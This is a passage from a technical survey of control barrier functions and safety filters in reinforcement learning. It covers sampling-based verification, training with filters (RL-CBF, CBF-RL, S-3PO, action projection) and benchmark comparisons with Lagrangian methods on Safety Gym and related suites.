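Random sampling takes much less computation, but it supports a weaker claim. If a share ε of the states in a region violates the condition, the probability that N independent random samples all pass is (1 − ε)^N. With N = 3,000 and ε = 0.1%, this probability is 5%. So if all 3,000 samples pass, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the states violate the condition. The samples must be new, since the network was fitted to its training data.

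This doesn't bound the probability of an accident, because the share refers to states drawn at random, whereas a filtered system often spends much of its time near the boundary. In the extreme case of the car's barrier, the violations lie on a line with no area, so any number of random samples will pass, and the filter drives the car onto that line. Simulating a full 0.1-second step, instead of computing ḣ from the gradient, makes the error easier to find because the test then fails in a band about 0.06 m/s wide at the edge of the region.

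The validity score that Tan and colleagues computed for CartPole is an estimate of this kind, but they gave no confidence level for it. The score often rose during training as the protected region shrank, so a high score can also mean that the region is very small.

Checking samples can prove that the condition holds in every state if the engineer knows how fast its value can change. Suppose the value changes by at most L per unit of distance in the state space, and every state lies within r of a sample. If every sample passes with a margin of at least L·r, every state passes. With L = 10 and a margin of 0.1, r must be at most 0.01. If distance is the largest difference in any one variable, a grid this fine in six dimensions has about 16 billion points per unit cube. For the car's barrier, no finite L exists because the gradient jumps at the kinks.

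### What a verified barrier still assumes

All these proofs are about a model, so they may not hold if the real dynamics differ from it, as with the car's worn brakes. To account for this, the engineer can add a margin for the model error before verifying. A proof also covers only the range of states the engineer specified, such as speeds up to 2 m/s for the car.

The filter also evaluates h at the measured state rather than the true state. If the distance sensor reads 0.1 m too long, the filter enforces d ≥ 0.4 + v instead of d ≥ 0.5 + v, and the car can come to rest 0.4 m from the wall.

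The verifier proves that a suitable action exists, but the filter still has to find and apply it. At a kink in a ReLU barrier, the filter has to solve one quadratic program for each adjoining linear piece instead of the usual single program. Each program has extra constraints that keep the state on its piece, and the filter uses the solution nearest to the proposed action. The continuous-time proofs also don't cover the time between samples, which needs its own margin.

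## Training a policy together with the barrier condition

The simplest way to combine a barrier function with reinforcement learning is to train the policy as usual and add the safety filter afterwards. But the filter changes some of the policy's actions, so the policy runs in an environment it never trained in. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig found that adding a filter after training lowered the return of a simulated quadrotor's policy by about 10%. Most researchers therefore include the barrier condition in training.

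Methods train a policy together with the barrier condition in three ways. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward when the policy's action violates the condition, but the environment still executes the action. Filtering corrects the action before the environment executes it. Constraining the policy update restricts how each training step may change the policy, so that the expected violation stays below a limit.

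| Method | Safety during training | Safety after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | No guarantee | No guarantee, though a large enough penalty can make the optimal policy safe |
| Filtering | As strong as the filter's own guarantee | The same, as long as the filter stays in place |
| Constraining the update | No guarantee for single steps | Limits the expected violation, up to estimation error |

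Only filtering can prevent violations starting at the first training step, and it needs some knowledge of the dynamics. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), which develops the third method, notes that no algorithm can guarantee safety at every training step without such knowledge.

### A reward built from the barrier condition

Unlike a penalty for being close to the wall, a penalty on the barrier condition depends on what the driver does next. For the braking car at d = 2.5 m and v = 1.5 m/s, using the index with n = 1 and k = 1, the barrier rule requires u ≤ −1 m/s². Accelerating at 1 m/s² violates the rule by 2, coasting violates it by 1, and braking at 1 m/s² or harder satisfies it. The penalty thus separates good actions from bad ones about a second before the car could cross the half-metre line.

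*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses such a penalty to train simulated vehicles that share their states by radio and cross a four-way intersection. For each pair of vehicles and each road edge, the program evaluates the barrier condition for the actions the vehicles are about to take. The penalty rises linearly with the violation up to a threshold and then stays constant. No filter corrects the actions. Xu and Alrifaee compared this penalty with ones based on distance and on time to collision, each at many settings. The score adds 1 for each vehicle that gets through, subtracts 1 for each collision, and subtracts a little for harsh driving.

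| Penalty based on | Mean score over all settings | Standard deviation across settings | Best score | Corrections a filter would make, at the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The main gain is easier tuning, since a well-tuned penalty on time to collision scored nearly as well. That comparison is tentative, because the best settings for all three methods include a value at the end of its tested range, so better settings may lie outside those ranges. The score also doesn't show how many collisions remained. Because the penalty averages over all other vehicles, one dangerous pair of vehicles counts for less as traffic grows.

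### Which action gets the credit

A filter can change the action a policy proposes before the environment executes it, so the designer must choose which of the two actions to record with the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the network that estimates an action's future reward, on the executed action. Otherwise the critic would assign outcomes to actions that never happened. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that on-policy algorithms must record the proposed action.

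On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy sampled. They raise the probability of an action that turned out better than expected and lower it otherwise. Suppose the car's policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the filter changes the result to −1. If the algorithm records −1, it treats −1 as a draw four standard deviations below the mean. The update to the mean is proportional to (action − mean)/variance, which is −8 here and about ±2 for a typical draw. If the step went worse than expected, the sign flips, and the update moves the policy strongly toward more acceleration.

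Recording the proposed action avoids this distortion, but the policy learns little from it. Every proposal above −1 leads to the same executed action and reward, so on average training does not favour a proposal of −0.9 over one of +2.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from any recorded action, so they can store the executed one. The critic then has correct data, but none for accelerations above −1 in this state. A policy that follows the critic's estimates can move into that range, where the critic only extrapolates.

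Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem action aliasing, meaning that many unsafe proposals map to one safe action. It also occurs when the action has several components. For the steering car at 1 m/s and 30° to the obstacle, the filter maps the proposals (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.29), and every proposal on the line between them, to (−0.5, 0.87).

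### RL-CBF: absorbing the corrections

An early remedy moves the policy itself to the executed action. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, call their method RL-CBF. It starts from a rough model of the dynamics,

s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)u_t + d(s_t),

in which f and g are known and d collects everything the model leaves out. A Gaussian process estimates d, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The barrier functions are linear in the state, h = p·s + q. The filter looks for the smallest correction c to the proposal u_r that satisfies

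p·(f + g(u_r + c) + μ) − κ|p|·σ + q ≥ (1 − η)h − ε,

where κ = 2 gives 95% confidence and η is the fraction of h that the system may use up in one step. The slack ε has a penalty weight of around 10¹², so it is positive only if no available correction works. If the slack never exceeds some value ε, the system stays where h ≥ −ε/η. With η = 0.1, for example, a slack of 0.01 enlarges the region by 0.1.

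A filter like this keeps the system safe, but the algorithm still updates the policy around its unsafe proposals. Cheng and colleagues therefore add the earlier corrections to the policy's output before the next round of training. If the car's first policy proposes +1 and the filter adds −2, the second round starts from −1, and random exploration varies the action around that permitted value. Each later round adds any new correction to the sum.

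Computing the sum exactly would require storing every past policy and solving a quadratic program for each, so a second neural network learns to predict it. Errors in this network don't affect safety, because the filter still checks the final action, but they mean that the theorem bounding how much reward an update can lose no longer applies.

Cheng and colleagues added the method to two standard algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update may move the policy, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy method. Both tests ran in simulation:

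- **Pendulum.** The controller had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. Its model overstated both the mass and the length by 40%. With RL-CBF, the pendulum never left the region during training, while both algorithms without a barrier left it by a wide margin. They also learned more slowly and less reliably. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the region. Under the last one, the filter was inactive.
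- **Car following.** The controller drove the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and earned reward for saving fuel and for keeping 3 m from its neighbours. The barrier required 2 m. The controller's model ignored drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and the accelerations were noisy. With RL-CBF, no violations occurred. Without it, almost every trial had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster with the barrier. DDPG never found a good policy, with or without it, but stayed safe with it.

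The theorem states that the region is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, but it relies on a confidence interval that holds for one state at a time, so the guarantee covers single steps rather than whole episodes. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a valid barrier function is available and leave learning one to future work.

### The filter as part of the environment

Another remedy keeps the learning algorithm unchanged and treats the filter as part of the environment. The action the policy proposes then counts as the action taken, and any change the filter makes to it is part of the environment's response. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that this does not reduce long-run reward if the filter is *perfect*, meaning that it changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest control-invariant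 set.

In the proof, the filter makes any policy safe, so no policy can earn more in the filtered environment than the best safe policy earns in the original one. The filter also leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same reward in both. The best reward in the filtered environment is therefore that of the best safe policy. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, and every training episode that starts in the set stays in it. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, training caused no violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

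Most barrier filters are stricter than safety requires. With n = 1 and k = 1, for example, the car at 2 m/s must start braking 2.5 m from the wall, although 1.5 m would be enough. The trained policy is then at best optimal among the policies the filter allows. The convergence result also covers only algorithms already proven to converge, and neural-network training seldom has such a proof.

The theorem applies only if the same filter stays in place after training. In the filtered environment, a policy that always proposes full acceleration near the wall earns the same reward as one that brakes by itself, so training can produce a policy that relies on the filter to brake. *Turning Safety into Competence*, a 2026 paper on robot games, keeps the same learned filter in training and deployment, and its policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* also adds no safety term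 to the task reward. It holds the filter fixed during each policy update and trains the filter separately on stored data, including old unsafe transitions.

### Penalizing the correction

To train the policy to propose safe actions itself, the designer can subtract α‖u_r − u‖² from the reward, where u_r is the proposed action, u is the executed action, and α sets the penalty's weight. In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because a policy that proposes the corrected action directly gets the same result without the penalty. An optimal policy therefore never needs a correction, however small α is.

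A policy that explores at random does incur a penalty. If the car's policy has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter corrects half of the actions it samples. To make corrections rare, the mean must be about −2, which is harder braking than the rule requires. The weight on the penalty therefore matters in practice.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure-eight. Their filter was not a barrier filter but a model predictive one, which plans a safe path over the next 20 steps, and they note that the training methods work with either kind. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm, with five random seeds per setting. Some policies trained without a filter, and two of these appear below, one with a penalty of 0.1 for each violation. The others trained with the filter, a penalty on corrections,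 and starting states from which the filter could find a safe path. The maximum return is 250:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
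| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a small penalty, the policy relied on the filter so heavily that it could hardly fly without it. With α = 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, but it varied far more across runs without it. All policies still violated the limits when the filter was removed. Training with the filter improved return by less than 2% over the best unfiltered training, well within the spread between runs, so the main benefit was that there were almost no violations during training. The few that remained came from slack in the filter's constraints.

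On a real quadrotor, policies trained in simulation with the filter scored 316 out of 375 with α = 1. Policies trained without it scored 264, or 312 with a violation penalty of 1.

### Differentiating through the filter

The filter can also become the last layer of the policy network. Training then computes how a change in the proposal changes the executed action and adjusts the proposal accordingly. For a filter with one linear constraint a·u + b ≥ 0, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is the identity matrix when the filter is inactive, and

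I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²

when it is active. Multiplying by this matrix removes the component along a, the direction in which the filter pushes. The steering car can still learn to slide along the boundary of its safe action set, but not to move back inside. The braking car has only one action component, so the derivative is zero and the policy learns nothing from corrected steps.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. In their experiments, action aliasing harmed learning more when the filter was part of the policy. Adding a penalty to the policy's loss made this approach match or outperform putting the filter in the environment in a range of environments, but it required more computation. Their analysis assumes a convex safe action set and does not cover widely used algorithms such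 as PPO and SAC.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot with a differentiable filter. An ensemble of networks h estimates whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps, and the filter limits how fast this estimate can fall. The paper adds an *anticipation loss*, the squared distance between the policy's mean action and the filtered action. Its gradient points along a, so it restores the direction that the projection removes.

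The filter has a closed form that includes slack:

u = u_r + (violation / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)) a,

where σ is the disagreement among the networks and λ the price of slack. With ‖a‖ = 1, λ = 1 and a violation of 2, the correction is 2 if the networks agree and 1 if σ is 1. The filter thus corrects less where the networks are less certain. A robust margin does the opposite. Ju and colleagues partly compensate by averaging only the more pessimistic networks.

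The policies were trained on flat ground and tested with noisy actions and sudden pushes, on both flat and uneven ground. The filtered policy fell less often than plain PPO and than PPO with an ordinary neural barrier. The filter worked best when it looked 25 steps, or half a second, ahead. Looking 50 steps ahead made it too cautious and lowered the return. The method learns from falls and has no safety proof, so it should be trained in simulation.

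### CBF-RL: removing the filter after training

Some researchers want to drop the filter once training ends. On a humanoid, noisy state estimates can make a running filter unreliable, and some filters need more computing time than the robot has. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters every action during training and adds a barrier reward with two parts. The first measures how much the policy's proposed action violates the condition. The second falls from 0 to −1 as the proposed action moves away from the filtered one. The filter acts on a simple model, such as a point that moves at a chosen velocity, and uses the closed-form solution for a single constraint, so it can run in 4,096 simulations at once.

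The closed form comes from the continuous-time condition, but the simulator moves in steps of Δt. For a system that chooses its own velocity, Yang and colleagues prove

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt),

where q_k is the position at step k and μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as linear during one step. Since μ shrinks faster than Δt, short steps recover the usual guarantee. The theorem requires a smooth h, whereas h in their navigation test is the smallest of several distances and has a kink wherever the nearest obstacle changes.

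In that test, a point robot had to cross a space with obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which it reached the goal:

| Training | With filter afterwards | Without filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without it. The barrier reward accounts for nearly all the safety that remains without the filter. The gap between 92.7% and 91.9% is within sampling error for 1,000 runs, but it widened to 91.7% against 87.6% when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

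The theorem bounds h only for filtered actions, so it no longer applies once the filter is removed. The remaining evidence is a measured failure rate, here 73 runs in 1,000, which applies to layouts like those in the test. An engineer can still run the filter in the background, as Xu and Alrifaee did, and record how often it would have changed the policy's action.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter. Using a camera to locate obstacles, the robot steered around them even when the operator directed it straight at them. For stairs, the barrier is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed stairs 0.3 m high without seeing them, while a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. Yang and colleagues gave no success rates for these demonstrations.

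### Constraining the update with imagined violations

Reward penalties require a weight, and a large reward can outweigh them. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead turns the violation into a constraint on the policy update. Its algorithm, S-3PO, uses the implicit safe set algorithm as a filter during training, so the agent never experiences an unsafe state. S-3PO teaches the policy what the filter prevented by computing an *imaginary cost*, the safety index φ after the proposed action minus φ after the corrected one. The simulator that runs the filter supplies both values.

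The imaginary cost measures danger more directly than the size of the correction does. When the steering car heads straight at an obstacle, changing its acceleration by 0.1 m/s² changes φ' by 0.1. When the car moves at 0.2 m/s with the obstacle 80° to the side, the same change in φ' requires a correction of 0.38. A penalty on the size of the correction would punish the second case more, although the danger is equal. In a test with four hazards, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations than a cost based on the correction.

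Each update maximizes reward while limiting how far the policy may move and keeping the expected largest imaginary cost in an episode at or below zero. Constraining the largest cost replaces a constraint for every step with a single one. If errors in the estimates leave no update that satisfies this constraint, the algorithm first lowers the cost, then returns to maximizing reward.

Sun and colleagues prove that if a training path has zero imaginary cost, the policy would follow the same path without the filter, and that path is safe. Because the imaginary cost is never negative, this would hold for almost every path if the expected maximum were exactly zero. A trained network only gets close to zero, and after a single unsafe proposal the proof no longer limits where the unfiltered path goes. Sun and colleagues leave this case to future work.

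The tests used simulated wheeled, swimming and four-legged robots. No violations occurred during training. After every 30,000 training steps, the policy ran for 10,000 steps without the filter, and its average cost came close to zero. The filter's interventions during training also fell almost to zero, while TRPO with the same filter kept relying on it. The results assume that the simulator matches the robot exactly during training, but the finished policy needs no simulator.

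### Exploration and the edge of the region

Filtering speeds up exploration by keeping the agent away from states that no good policy visits. In the quadrotor experiment, agents with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than unfiltered agents. With all the modifications, filtered agents passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions, but each training step took five times as long, so reaching that return in simulation took about twice as much computing time. Filtering is more worthwhile when interactions are slow or expensive. With the slower simulator that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used for the real quadrotor, unfiltered steps were only 13% faster than filtered ones.

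A filter can stop exploration altogether at the edge of the region. On the boundary of the car's largest control-invariant set, full braking is the only permitted action, so the car brakes fully whatever action the policy proposes. A more cautious index leaves the agent several actions to compare, but keeps it farther from the wall.

Many tasks reward the agent for approaching the safety limit. In the quadrotor experiment, the figure-eight extended beyond the permitted positions, so the policy had to fly along the limit to track it accurately. There, the filter corrects a policy that doesn't account for it at every step, and the commands can start to chatter between the policy's action and the correction. Training with the filter and a strong penalty on corrections reduced the rate of change of the rotor commands by up to 82%, compared with a policy trained without either.

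Relying on the filter also leaves no margin for errors in its model. The car with worn brakes stopped 4 cm inside the forbidden zone because the filter did not brake until the last moment its model allowed. A policy that has learned to brake earlier would rarely be affected by that error, while one that always accelerates until the filter takes over is affected on every approach.

A filter can also hold a robot in place, as with the point robot stuck behind a round obstacle. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks, and cases where no action is permitted, as open problems for hard barrier filters in reinforcement learning. A penalty on corrections pushes a stuck policy to change its proposed action, but the policy can also avoid the penalty by proposing to stand still. For the policy to learn the detour, exploration has to find it and the task reward has to make it worthwhile.

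## Barrier filters compared with Lagrangian methods

The main alternative to a barrier filter is a Lagrangian method, which needs only the cost that the environment returns, not a model of the dynamics or a barrier function. Most comparisons of the two use the Safety Gym benchmark or one of its successors.

### Safety Gym and its successors

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated robot tasks for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints while they train. A robot has to reach a series of goal positions or push a box to them. It should avoid solid obstacles, such as pillars, and hazards, which are circles on the floor that it can enter but that add to its safety cost. The robots range from a simple one with two action components to a four-legged one with 12. The benchmark has 18 environments, and each episode starts with a new random layout, so an agent can't succeed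 by memorizing a path.

Every environment returns the reward and the cost separately. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this over the simpler practice of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, because designers have no rule for choosing in advance the penalty that corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

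Three measures are recommended for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods. The *return* is the total reward per episode at the end of training, and the *episode cost* is the total cost per episode at that point. The *cost rate* is the average cost per step over all of training. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and an agent trained for 10 million steps breaks the constraint on 20% of the first million steps and never again. Its final episode cost is zero, but its cost rate is 0.02, which corresponds to 200,000 unsafe steps. For a robot that learns in the real world, the cost rate matters at least as much as the final episode cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark studies nevertheless compare only the return and cost of the final policy.

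*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated the benchmark. It includes tasks in which a walking robot must stay below a speed limit. Kushwaha and Biron note in their review that it comes with SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms for one or several agents. *GUARD* (2023), from the research group behind the implicit safe set algorithm, lets users build their own tasks and includes its own versions of the standard algorithms. It reports scores relative to TRPO, whereas other papers use PPO as the reference, so readers can't compare the ratios across papers.

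Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare methods from control theory and reinforcement learning on equal terms. The benchmark therefore supplies the equations of motion and constraints as formulas, and can add repeatable disturbances to actions, measurements and the robot's inertia.

### Why a cost limit of zero is hard

Let R be the expected return, J the expected cost per episode and d the cost limit. A Lagrangian method looks for the policy and the penalty weight λ that solve

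max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of R − λ(J − d).

Training alternates between improving the policy on R − λJ and changing λ in proportion to J − d. The weight λ therefore rises while the cost J is above the limit d and falls while J is below it. PPO-Lagrangian applies this scheme to PPO.

With a limit of zero, λ never falls, because J is never negative, and it rises more slowly as violations become rarer. Suppose λ has reached 5, and cutting corners near a hazard adds 0.1 to the average return and 0.01 to the average cost. Cutting corners increases the penalized objective until λ reaches 10. If each update adds 0.05·J to λ, raising it from 5 to 10 takes 10,000 updates, or 300 million steps at 30,000 steps per update. Real implementations use other update rules, but their signal shrinks in the same way.

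Constrained policy optimization (CPO) has no penalty weight that changes gradually. At each update, it maximizes the predicted gain in return while limiting how far the policy may move and requiring that

J + (predicted change in J) ≤ d.

CPO predicts the cost from learned estimates, so the true cost can exceed the limit. When this happens, CPO applies a recovery rule under which updates only lower the cost.

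In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) measured how the cost limit d affects CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym. With d = 0.5, the average cost of both methods fell to about 0.5. With d = 0, both still committed violations after training had converged. They also tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. With d = −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations. With d = −1, it reached zero, but its return dropped sharply because it was only lowering cost. With negative limits, PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with d = 0.

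Violations are also frequent during training. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) measured the share of policies run during training that were unsafe on 12 Safety Gym tasks. For PPO-Lagrangian, the share was 34% to 90%. For CPO, it was 10% to 89% on the eight tasks with simpler robots and zero on the four tasks with the four-legged robot, where CPO earned at most 1.4% of PPO's return, so the robot had hardly learned to do anything. Their own method adds a logarithmic penalty that grows to infinity as an update nears the cost limit. It kept the share of unsafe policies at 4% or less on 11 tasks, but never earned more than 68% of PPO's return.

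### PPO-ISSA on eight tasks

Zhao and colleagues combined PPO with the implicit safe set algorithm, which replaces an unsafe action after trying alternatives in the simulator. They compared PPO-ISSA, as the combination is called, with plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a learned safety layer. The safety layer, which dates from 2018, also corrects actions, but it predicts the next cost with a model that is linear in the action and fitted to recorded data. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of zero.

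The researchers built eight environments from Safety Gym's components, with one or four obstacles each, and trained every method with five random seeds. The cost of entering a hazard is the depth of the intrusion at each step, and touching a pillar costs 1. Each cell below gives the return and then the episode cost, as multiples of PPO's:

| Task and obstacles (size) | PPO-ISSA | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Safety layer |
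|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard (0.05) | 1.08 / 0 | 1.00 / 1.59 | 1.01 / 1.05 | 1.04 / 1.03 |
| Goal, 4 hazards (0.05) | 0.96 / 0 | 0.98 / 0.70 | 1.02 / 0.55 | 1.01 / 0.92 |
| Goal, 1 hazard (0.15) | 1.01 / 0 | 1.09 / 0.34 | 1.01 / 0.55 | 1.02 / 0.90 |
| Goal, 4 hazards (0.15) | 0.90 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.33 | 1.04 / 0.95 |
| Goal, 1 pillar (0.15) | 1.06 / 0 | 0.97 / 0.20 | 0.98 / 0.33 | 1.02 / 0.95 |
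| Goal, 4 pillars (0.15) | 0.97 / 0 | 1.04 / 0.11 | 1.06 / 0.30 | 1.09 / 1.06 |
| Push, 1 hazard (0.15) | 0.84 / 0 | 1.12 / 0.36 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 1.11 / 0.69 |
| Push, 4 hazards (0.15) | 0.73 / 0 | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.33 | 0.91 / 1.08 |

PPO-ISSA also caused no violations during training, with a cost rate of zero in all eight environments. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rates were 0.16 to 0.86 times PPO's, and CPO's were 0.22 to 0.94 times PPO's. The safety layer hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues explain that its linear model is inaccurate for these robots and that it uses the benchmark's raw cost, which the robot doesn't always have an action to lower.

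Zhao and colleagues report that, overall, PPO-ISSA earned 95% of the return of the three safe baselines. The gap was larger on the pushing task with one hazard, where PPO-ISSA earned 0.84 and PPO-Lagrangian 1.12. With four hazards, PPO-ISSA, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO all earned about a quarter less than PPO, which suggests that avoiding the hazards lowers return for any method. PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 1.59 on the one-hazard task probably means little, because a robot seldom hits a single tiny hazard and a few extra hits change the ratio a lot.

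Some of the baseline figures look like copying errors. CPO has a cost of 0.328 in three environments, and the safety layer's cost and cost rate each repeat across two environments. The zeros for PPO-ISSA don't depend on these entries.

The researchers then tested the four-legged robot, which has 80 state variables, on a goal task with one hazard. PPO-ISSA had no violations and the highest return. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had much lower returns than plain PPO, consistent with the near-zero returns Sikchi and colleagues measured on this robot. A walking robot can't meet the safety theorem's assumptions about acceleration and turning at every moment of its stride, so the proof doesn't cover this result, and the evidence for it is five training runs.

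### Unequal information

The filter had exact predictions from the simulator and the true distance to each obstacle, which the baselines lacked. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn from the robot's sensor readings, including a simulated lidar, and from the cost they had already incurred. They also ran with the benchmark's default settings, which its developers had not tuned for a cost limit of zero.

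Counting training steps favours the filter too, because the count leaves out its simulated trials.

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves that if f is unknown in control-affine dynamics, a controller that has only the current measurement can't guarantee safety, even if it knows g exactly. For example, if the braking car is on a slope of unknown steepness, no particular braking force is certain to be enough. With a very short history, the controller can infer the slope from the car's latest change in speed under a known action, but it still needs partial knowledge of how its actions affect the system. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO start without any such knowledge, so violations early in training were to be expected. The comparison therefore measures the value of an exact simulator as much as the value of the barrier condition.

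The tasks also suited the filter. Every constraint was a circle to avoid in the plane, the case the safety index was designed for, and the environments were sparse. PPO-Lagrangian kept at least 72% of PPO's return in these environments. On the 12 standard tasks that Sikchi and colleagues used, it kept at most 83%, and less than 10% on five of them. Safety and task reward conflict much more in those 12 tasks, so PPO-ISSA's small loss of return may not carry over to them.

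A comparison is fairer when the filter has to learn its model, but it may then need to collect data without protection, as the safeguard with a learned model did in Safety Gym. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) makes the difference in prior knowledge explicit by grouping its baselines into runtime filters, including a barrier filter; methods that build on an existing safe controller; and constrained reinforcement learning, including a Lagrangian method.

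### Changing the cost instead of the action

He et al. asked whether Lagrangian methods could reach zero violations without a filter if the cost signal were better. The original cost is zero until the robot is inside a hazard, so they first tried adding a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to an obstacle. With this added cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return. A cost that suits one algorithm may therefore not suit another.

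AutoCost searches for the extra cost automatically. The extra cost is a neural network with 41 parameters that takes the lidar readings for obstacles as input and never outputs a negative number. The search works as follows:

1. It creates 50 random networks.
2. For each network, it trains one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian, using the sum of the original and the extra cost.
3. It ranks the networks by how often the trained agents violate the original constraint and keeps the best 10%. If more than 10% reach zero, it keeps those with the highest return.
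4. It makes the next generation by randomly changing the parameters of the networks it kept.

No network in the first generation led to zero violations, but several in later generations did. The researchers picked the one of these with the highest return. They had found it on a goal task with hazards and the simplest robot, but it also gave zero violations after convergence with pillars, the pushing task and a two-wheeled car, for both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. With the four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because CPO didn't learn to move. Returns were lower than without the extra cost.

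The learned cost is positive in a band around each hazard, so it works like a margin. The sum of the two costs never fell to its limit of zero in training, so the agents still broke the training constraint, but in the band rather than in the hazard. A hand-made margin three times the original size also gave zero violations, but with a much lower return.

The network's input includes distances but not speeds, so the extra cost, unlike a safety index, is the same for two states at the same position even if a violation is unavoidable from only one of them. For the braking car, a band would have to extend 1 m beyond the half-metre limit to give a car entering at 2 m/s just enough room to stop. A slow car in the band would receive the same cost, although it could stop within centimetres.

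AutoCost needs no model of the dynamics, but its zero-violation results apply only to trained policies. Each generation of its search takes 100 training runs, all of which can include violations, and the trained policy has no proof of safety. He et al. say that the network they found is specific to Safety Gym's sensors and that other algorithms might need a more cautious cost.

### Where the barrier filter loses

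Kushwaha and Biron also compared their Koopman barrier filter with Lagrangian and fixed-penalty versions of the same algorithm, SAC. Each cell gives the return and the share of unsafe steps, averaged over three seeds:

| Task | Barrier filter | Lagrangian | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 88.6 / 0% | 34.0 / 20.4% | 54.4 / 21.8% |
| CartPole, tracking | 97.0 / 0% | 20.8 / 33.2% | 89.3 / 18.3% |
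| Quadrotor, hovering | 195.5 / 0.4% | 196.3 / 0.5% | 195.3 / 0.3% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 170.6 / 0.4% | 194.3 / 1.5% | 192.7 / 0.7% |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,607 / 37.0% | 2,801 / 3.3% | 2,826 / 13.1% |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,290 / 82.8% | 6,781 / 97.7% | 7,267 / 97.8% |

On Walker, the filter did worse than the Lagrangian method on both measures because its model could not predict the foot impacts accurately, and the Lagrangian method doesn't need to predict them. On HalfCheetah, no method came near the speed limit, and the filtered agent's return was 70% lower than plain SAC's 7,741. Kushwaha and Biron attribute this gap mainly to the penalty that pushed the policy toward permitted actions during training, which discouraged fast running even where the filter had almost no effect.

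On quadrotor tracking, the filter had the lowest share of unsafe steps, but the fixed penalty came within 0.3 percentage points and had a 13% higher return. The filter's return also varied far more between seeds.

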